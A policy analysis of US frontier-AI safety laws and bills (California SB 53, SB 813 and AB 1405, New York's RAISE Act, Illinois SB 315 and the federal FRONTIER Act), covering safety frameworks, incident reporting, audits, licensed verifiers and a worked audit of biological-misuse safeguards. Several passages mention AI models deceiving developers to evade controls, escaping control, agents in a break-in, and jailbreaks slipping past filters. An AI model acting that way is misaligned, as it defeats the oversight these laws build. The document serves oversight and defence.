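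The three laws are built on the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, according to Mondaq, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

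### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, deals with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

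A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. In the framework, it has to describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them;
- applying mitigations when a test shows a potential for catastrophe;
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
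- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework;
- securing the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to serious incidents;
- making sure staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. On third parties, for example, a developer could presumably write that it uses them when it thinks they would help. It can also change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

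A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card. Readers might learn from a summary that the model stayed below the company's biological threshold, but not how hard the test was.

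SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only employees use, but a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. They are the closest thing in SB 53 to a risk report, but the state receives only the summary, and its content depends on how much the developer has assessed.

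Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to comply with the developer's own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes legally binding once it appears in the framework, at least until the developer changes it.

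### The first year of SB 53

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that when the law took effect, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. The article also advised company lawyers to decide for themselves what some undefined terms mean, including "discover". A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so the meaning of the word affects the deadline.

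It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, the year's best-known incident. To count as critical, an incident must involve death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to bring it out. Nobody has reported injuries from the break-in, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and on what the test was designed to bring out.

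This fits *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, which concludes that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. The title describes the theory behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The approach is meant to deal with a dilemma, since rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

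Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. On verification, they want the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test what companies claim. (One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.)

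The attorney general can sue over a false claim, but SB 53 does not yet provide for inspections or audits that would reveal one. To discover false claims, the state has to rely on incidents, outside researchers and employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a danger. The Office's first yearly report on incidents, which will be anonymised, is not due until 2027.

### How New York differs

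New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. It is still stricter in a few places. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the developers' expense. The department also has broad power to make rules, and could perhaps use it to set how much detail is enough.

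| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| What a framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
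| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. A developer can instead follow a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only a law that also requires audits can qualify.

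The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires developers to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries about internal use and avoid misleading statements. The incident reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so an auditor could give a good report to a developer that told the state about an incident a month late.

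An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so a court might have to decide whether Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would be disqualified from auditing the company.

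The developer chooses the auditor. Nothing in Section 10 would stop it from replacing a critical firm with a more lenient one, which was Albert's worry about X. (California has since passed separate laws on who may audit AI, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.)

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report that covers:

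- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve its procedures for complying;
- the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority;
- who did the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, how they worked and what information they reviewed.

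Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. For example, if the auditor found that a former contractor could still reach the model weights, the developer might redact the details on cybersecurity grounds. The state would then know that there was a deviation but not what to look for. The EU's regulators, by contrast, receive complete audit reports from online platforms.

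The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests if the state obtains them, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one, perhaps during an investigation.

A bad audit carries no automatic penalty. According to the National Law Review, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and may seek penalties from a developer that skips its audit, publishes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. The audit report would mainly serve as evidence in such a case. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, with a maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation, compared with 3% of turnover in the EU. For the smallest developer the audit covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of yearly revenue, and for the largest it is a far smaller share.

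### A promise to test for biological misuse

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological misuse before release, and it released four models last year. An auditor could take the release dates from the transparency reports, find the test record for each model and compare the dates. The auditor would also need to confirm that the tested version was the one customers received, since the developer may have trained the model further after the test. The auditor could also check whether the published summary matches the test result.

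To assess the internal controls, the auditor could ask what would happen if an impatient manager tried to release an untested model. One company's software might block the release until somebody files a test result, while another company's only control might be a line on a checklist. Both companies may have tested all four models last year, but the one with the checklist is more likely to miss a test next year.

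Now suppose the developer tested three of the models on time and the fourth two days after release, because its specialists were busy, and the late result was reassuring. The Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations", so the auditor has to judge whether the delay counts as either. One auditor might find substantial compliance, since the delay was short and did no harm. Another might object that the fourth model was the most capable and was available for two days before anyone knew whether it could help someone make a weapon. Even if the auditor finds substantial compliance, the attorney general could still seek a penalty, because the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework and doesn't mention substantial compliance.

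The wording of the promise has other gaps. The developer might not count a model as new if it has only had another month of training. It could also let its employees use an untested model for months, since it promised only to test before release. More importantly, the promise doesn't specify how hard the test must be or what result would stop the release, so either ten multiple-choice questions or a long laboratory study would satisfy it.

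The more vaguely a developer writes, the less an auditor can find wrong, as these invented promises show:

| Promise in the framework | Enough to satisfy an auditor | What the auditor could object to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We consider biological risks carefully before release." | Minutes of a meeting where managers discussed them | Almost nothing |
| "We test every new model for biological misuse before release." | A dated result for each model, however easy the test | A missing or late test |
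| "Before release, five outside biologists each spend 40 hours seeking dangerous help from the final version. We delay the release if any of them gets complete instructions." | Contracts, time records, transcripts and the record of the decision | Too few biologists or hours, the wrong version, or a release despite a bad result |

A developer that promises to use five biologists could face a penalty for using four, while a competitor with a vaguer promise could use none without penalty. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, even if they intend to do just as much.

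The attorney general could still argue that a developer with only vague sentences hasn't described its approach at all, which would itself break the law. That argument should be easier to make in New York, which requires detail. A developer that replaces a specific promise with a vague one must also publish and justify the change, so journalists and competitors will notice. But this doesn't help if the developer was vague from the start.

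### Whether the audit already splits up the risk report

The Illinois audit comes fairly close to what the reader of Greenblatt's essay had in mind. Several of the ten subjects in a framework are mitigation practices, such as securing model weights and responding to incidents. An auditor will probably have to check them one at a time, and a regulator can act on the findings.

But the Illinois auditor splits up the framework rather than the risk report, and a framework need not show which safeguards the company relies on when it claims a risk is acceptable. The auditor might therefore spend as long on a minor procedure as on the one filter that makes the biological risk acceptable. The Act also requires one overall judgement on compliance, whereas an auditor under the Digital Services Act gives a separate conclusion for each duty. An Illinois auditor may well organise the report by subject,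 but readers can't count on being able to compare how two developers handle their model weights.

Section 10's ban on misleading statements also lets the auditor check claims in the risk report, because it applies to anything a large developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If Anthropic tells readers that a filter covers a group of users, an auditor could check whether it does. It would be much harder to call a conclusion such as "the risk is very low" misleading, because the Act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

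A yearly audit might also come too late, because a gap like Anthropic's 11 months without biological filters for contractors could open after one audit and close before the next. To catch it, the auditor would have to test the controls' operating effectiveness over the whole year, and SB 315 doesn't specify whether assessing internal controls includes this.

### One framework for several laws

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, the same day that the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315. According to Mondaq, the company had endorsed the bill, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Mondaq describes the framework as designed to align with the laws of all three states, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only California's law and the EU's Code of Practice as examples of the legal requirements it covers.

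The risks that the framework addresses include cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This list shows the EU's influence, since the EU code has almost the same four risks, while California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention harmful manipulation by name. The framework also covers model reports, security, incident response, advice from outside experts and its own updates.

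A single document is convenient for OpenAI and could also help auditors. If every regulator holds the company to the same text, an auditor's findings in Illinois may interest officials in California and Brussels, who would otherwise have to investigate themselves.

OpenAI's main safety framework is still the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. The governance framework contains the parts relevant to specific legal duties. If OpenAI treats only the governance framework as its framework under SB 315, the auditor may have no reason to check the additional practices, which could be among the most useful, especially for models in training. A company can then decide whether an outsider will check a promise by moving it from one document to the other.

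### Who should write the standard

Supporters compare the new audits to financial ones. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

The comparison with financial audits is weaker when it comes to the standard the auditor applies. A company can't choose its own definition of profit, but for much of a developer's framework, an Illinois auditor will have to check whether the developer consistently followed its own definitions. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. SB 315 requires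 a developer to describe how it incorporates such standards, but doesn't specify which ones to follow.

Auditing a company against its own promises is still useful. If an outsider had compared their practices with a clear written promise, OpenAI might have discovered its unmonitored training runs sooner, and Anthropic might have discovered its unfiltered contractors sooner. But if two companies make different promises and both keep them, the audits will not show which company is safer.

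On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts that could change California's approach (summarised in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The experts propose that the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards, and that independent testers verify safety throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

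California could set a baseline, the least demanding biological test it would accept. An auditor could then object if a developer's test consisted of ten multiple-choice questions. As with any direct rule, the state would have to keep the baseline up to date.

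## Licensed verifiers: California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois lets each developer choose its own auditor and write most of the promises the auditor checks. California has passed two laws about auditors, although it doesn't require anyone to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

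### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers.

A registered auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. It can't look for a job with the company during the audit, and it can't do the audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This independence rule is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests, and could make it harder for Accenture to audit Anthropic.

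Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some rules on independence and reporting to the agency, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them. This exemption could matter a lot if accounting firms dominate AI audits, as they did the first audits of online platforms.

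The second law creates a more select group of auditors. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which the state designates because they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must decide how it will suspend verifiers for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

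Designated verifiers report to the agency and the legislature every year on their own methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require them to report what they found at any company.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version included a second kind of audit, an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but the legislature dropped it. So the state will select auditors who know how to assess risk, but the law defines only a compliance audit.

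The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary, and the text expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. An executive order Newsom issued the same month raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside companies, which neither law provides for.

The September White House accord is voluntary too, so a company that signed it and later dismissed its outside auditor would break no law.

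### Why a company might volunteer

SB 813 gives companies one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI system, an audit of the system against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The developer produces an audit from three months earlier, which found that the developer's monitoring covered every agent. A jury could treat the audit as evidence of care. The hospital could answer that the developer had changed the model since the audit, or it could use the audit as evidence against the developer if the auditor had recommended a repair that nobody made.

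Some invented figures show when the incentive works. An audit costs $2 million, and the company sees a 5% chance of a $500 million lawsuit. If the audit would cut its chance of losing that lawsuit from 40% to 30%, it saves the company an average of

0.05 × 0.10 × $500 million = $2.5 million,

so it is worth buying. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 2%, the saving falls to $1 million and the company does better without the audit. The incentive is weakest for companies that don't expect anyone to sue them, including those that are wrong about this.

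It is also too weak for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion has the same amount at stake whether its model does $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

The clause depends on the standard the auditor used and doesn't mention state designation. A company might get the same help in court from an ordinary registered auditor, and would then have little reason to choose one of the verifiers that SB 813 was written to create.

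### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the verifiers.

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe repairs and check that the developer made them, and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular dangers would advise on these decisions.

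Only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would assess both released models and those used only inside the company.

The verifier would report at least every six months. Suppose it finds that a developer has left its biological filters off for a group of contractors, and reports this on 1 March. The timetable would then be:

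- 1 March: the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, with the repairs it recommends.
- By 15 March: the developer tells the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
- By 22 March: the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- By 31 March: the developer sends this opinion to the Under Secretary with its own account, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

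If the verifier decides between its six-monthly reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

### What follows from a bad verdict

A developer that fails to hire a verifier, refuses it access or misses a report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for declining to make a recommended repair. The developer in the example would meet its reporting duty by answering on time that it will leave the filters off. The verifier would call that response inadequate and the public would probably hear about it, but the bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide in future rules when a repair is compulsory.

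If the verifier decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with a renewable final order of 90 days. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobey could go to prison for up to ten years.

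Much therefore depends on how the Secretary interprets "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The Secretary might apply that definition to any model that poses a material risk today, or almost never apply it. If the Secretary reads it narrowly, a developer could operate for a long time with safeguards that its own verifier considers inadequate. Unlike Britain's offshore rules, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone's approval in advance.

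### Kept promises and adequate safeguards

The bill also contains a yearly compliance audit, copied closely from the Illinois law. Very large developers would face both checks:

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Do its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it? |
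| Developers covered | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed verifier |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Main consequence | A penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework | A public response, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

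Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the verifier's job as assessing whether a framework is adequate "when followed properly". The compliance auditor then checks whether the company follows it.

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promise to have five biologists test each model before release without examining anything the company does about cyber attacks. To judge whether five biologists are enough, a verifier also has to know how capable the model is, how many people have access to it, what the filter would catch if the biologists missed something, and how easily a thief could copy the weights. Five might be plenty for a weak model with a good filter, but far too few for a strong model that employees use without a filter.

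The bill's standard also includes benefits, so the verifier needs an estimate of those too. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2%.

If the verifier accepts the company's claim that the benefits are worth $200 billion, the limit rises to 20%. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and a verifier could be much more careful, but the definition doesn't rule it out. Either limit is far more lenient than the one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues used in their sample safety case.

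Anthropic's risk reports contain roughly this information: the routes to harm, the tests, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the benefits. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to write such a report for the verifier, so the verifier would have to assemble the equivalent from records and interviews. The verifier could divide this work, because the bill lets it subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest. It would remain responsible for the whole assessment, even if a biology specialist and a security specialist both overlooked the employees with unfiltered access.

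### Whether developers would shop for a lenient verifier

The developer chooses its verifier, and the bill doesn't stop it from switching to a friendlier one. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that a "competitive market" will work because the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work doesn't hold up. (Fathom has a stake in the idea, since California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill.)

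On paper, revocation is a serious threat. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. Other grounds for revocation include loss of independence and obsolete methods.

However, the government has to discover that the verifier was wrong. If a model's safeguards leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a verifier that calls them excellent has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a catastrophe that would expose its mistake. This verifier would win business because it is cheaper and more pleasant to deal with than a strict one. Smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happen more often and would reveal some bad assessments sooner, just as gas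 leaks reveal problems on platforms that never explode. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and doing so routinely would probably discourage leniency more than waiting for accidents would.

The revocation rule might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases buried the important hazards among trivial ones, and verifiers' reports could do the same.

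The licence matters more because the bill largely protects verifiers from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. But the protection also removes the threat of ruinous lawsuits that is supposed to keep financial auditors honest.

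### Whether there are enough verifiers

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers much the same three kinds of danger as California's. If six companies each needed two reports a year on all three, and every part took as long as METR's 11-week study at Anthropic, the work would come to

6 × 2 × 3 × 11 = 396 team-weeks a year,

enough to keep about eight teams fully occupied. Repeat assessments should go faster, but METR's study didn't involve testing every safeguard either.

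Even eight teams may be hard to find, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that make them, and the bill calls for verifiers to be independent of the whole industry. A strict Under Secretary might reject Accenture because of its business with Anthropic, and would at least question METR's free credits from AI companies. A lax one could quickly fill the market with firms that depend on the industry.

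Under the bill, developers would have no duty to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence goes to one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. One flaw is that the first verifier might have room for only one client, yet its licence would start the one-year period for every very large developer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, would report to Congress each year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

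### Whether the tests are good enough

Even a well-staffed verifier would have no generally accepted test for whether a model could, for example, escape its developer's control. The bill deals with this by having each applicant propose its own methods. Fathom thinks writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and King praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law.

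This is a good argument against putting today's tests into a statute. But the Under Secretary would still need a way to tell good methods from bad ones when deciding on licences. The licensing rules would also have to be written within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Several verifiers would help if they tested the same model with different methods and compared the results. If each worked for a different developer, readers couldn't tell whether a favourable report was due to a safer model or an easier test.

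California's bill allows more time than the federal one and requires less. The state agency has until 2028 to consider existing standards and set criteria, and it must review them regularly. It has to certify that a verifier is competent to do the work, but not that any method is adequate to prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI has supported both kinds of check in principle, through its endorsement of the Illinois law and its leaders' November proposal on the burden of proof. The proposal left open who would decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to licensed verifiers.

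### State laws and the bill's prospects

The July version of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. AB 1405 and SB 813 might also survive, because they impose duties on auditors rather than developers.

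A June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, but the July bill has no time limit. One safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, thinks even three years is too long to prevent states from responding to new risks, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, particularly for small businesses.

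Trahan has since shifted towards letting states keep their own laws. An outline she released on 19 November would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the outline became law, Illinois could probably keep its audits where they are stricter than the federal ones.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries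 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, and Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by the end of November. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the chances of the version that leaves stronger state laws in place.

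## Splitting one risk report into audits: a worked example

The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier give parts of its assessment to specialists, but it leaves the verifier to decide what the parts are. To see how the assessment could be divided, suppose a company's risk report claims that its released model poses a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon.

The company, its standards and most of the numbers below are imaginary. Its safeguards are of the same general kinds as those Anthropic has described publicly. In a report on its ASL-3 protections, which it applies to more dangerous models, Anthropic lists real-time filters, after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic places safeguards like these within a broader argument that covers the threat, its models'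 capabilities, the mitigations and the outlook for both known and novel weapons.

### From one claim to six practices

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a way to find the parts. An auditor traces the steps by which a danger could turn into harm and marks each point where the company could interrupt them. Every such point is a candidate for an audit, much like an item on an offshore operator's list of safety-critical elements. Their own example concerns cyber attacks, but the method also works for the biological claim:

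| Supporting claim | Practice behind it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The company knows how much the model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. | Testing before release |
| 2. The company has considered every serious route to harm. | None |
| 3. People who ask for dangerous help rarely get it. | Filtering of requests and answers; response to reported flaws |
| 4. People with special access don't misuse it. | Vetting |
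| 5. The company notices people who keep trying, and shuts them out. | Monitoring and bans |
| 6. Nobody can run the model outside the company's control. | Protection of model weights |
| 7. The remaining risk is low. | None |

The fourth claim is there because some customers have a good reason to use the model with weaker filters. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the company would refuse to give a stranger.

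Claims 2 and 7 have no practice behind them, so a regulator who divides the work by practice gives them to nobody.

### What the auditors would need to read

Gomez and colleagues sort audit evidence into four kinds, which they take from Homewood and colleagues:

- Structural evidence includes policies, organisation charts and board minutes. An auditor learns from it what the company intends and who is responsible.
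- Procedural evidence includes written procedures and system specifications, which describe how a safeguard should work.
- Operational evidence includes interviews, walkthroughs and incident records. An auditor uses it to find out what staff do in practice.
- Technical evidence includes logs, test results, software settings and the model weights themselves. It gives the auditor a direct view of how the systems behave.

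An auditor with only the first two kinds can judge a safeguard's design but not its operating effectiveness. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

The evidence that supports the strongest conclusions would also do the most harm if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read technical evidence in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network access. Auditors can examine material there but can't copy it, and the company records what they do. Auditors who check only policies would not use the clean room. If the company refuses to show technical evidence even there, the auditor should offer no more than "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

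### A one-day audit or a period audit

Technology companies already buy two kinds of audit that differ in the time they cover. SOC 2 reports examine how a company protects its customers' data and keeps its services running, and AI developers commission them for their ordinary security. According to the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a Type I report assesses whether controls are suitably designed and in place at one point in time. A Type II report also covers operating effectiveness over at least six months, and the auditor checks a sample of days from that period. (Another firm, in Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, gives the usual period as 6 to 18 months.)

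A Type I audit is quick and suits a company that has just repaired something. Wolf & Company mentions a reset after a significant event as one typical use. After Anthropic switched its biological filters back on for contractors, a Type I audit could have confirmed that they were running on a given day, but only an audit covering a longer period could have shown that they stayed on.

Even a period audit can miss a short failure if the auditor samples days. Suppose the period has 180 days, the filters were off for two of them, and the auditor checks 25 days at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the bad days is

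1 − (155/180 × 154/179) ≈ 26%.

An auditor has little need to sample when a computer runs the control, because software can check every day's records. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing, and warn that it is expensive to set up and that somebody then has to audit the software. Sampling makes more sense for work that people do, such as reading a customer's application for special access.

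A longer audit period doesn't help if the audit covers the wrong systems. A SOC 2 auditor reports on the controls that a company's management describes. If Anthropic's description had covered the public service but left out the contractors' platforms, an auditor could have checked all 11 months and found the filters working every day.

### The six audits

The imaginary company has three filters. One reads the user's request, another reads the model's answer, and a third reads the whole conversation. The standards in this table are invented, and a real regulator might want stricter ones:

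| Practice | Standard | Test | Main evidence | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Specialists test the final version without its safeguards, using the best known methods of drawing out its abilities | Match the tested version to the released one; repeat some of the tests | Procedural: test methods. Operational: interviews with testers. Technical: full results | Every release |
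| Filtering | All three filters run on every route to the model, and each misses at most 10% of test requests | Look for traffic that bypassed a filter; attack each filter with new requests | Procedural: specifications. Technical: settings and logs | Logs continuously; attacks every three months |
| Vetting for special access | Staff confirm each applicant's identity, employer and need, and access ends after a year | Check a random sample of files; apply under a false identity | Structural: rules on who qualifies. Operational: application files and interviews | Every six months |
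| Monitoring and bans | Staff review a flagged account within 24 hours and close it if the user wants a weapon | Stage some misuse and time the response; see whether a banned user can return | Operational: case records. Technical: alert logs | Every three months |
| Response to reported flaws | Staff fix a serious jailbreak within seven days and test variations on it | Follow a sample of reports from arrival to repair; retry the old attacks | Operational: reports and repair records. Technical: results of retests | Every six months, and after any jailbreak that works on most requests |
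| Protection of weights | No one person can copy the weights, and all access is temporary | Compare the access list with current staff and their duties; hire a team to attempt a theft | Structural: who is responsible. Procedural: approval rules. Technical: access logs | Access logs continuously; attempted theft once a year |

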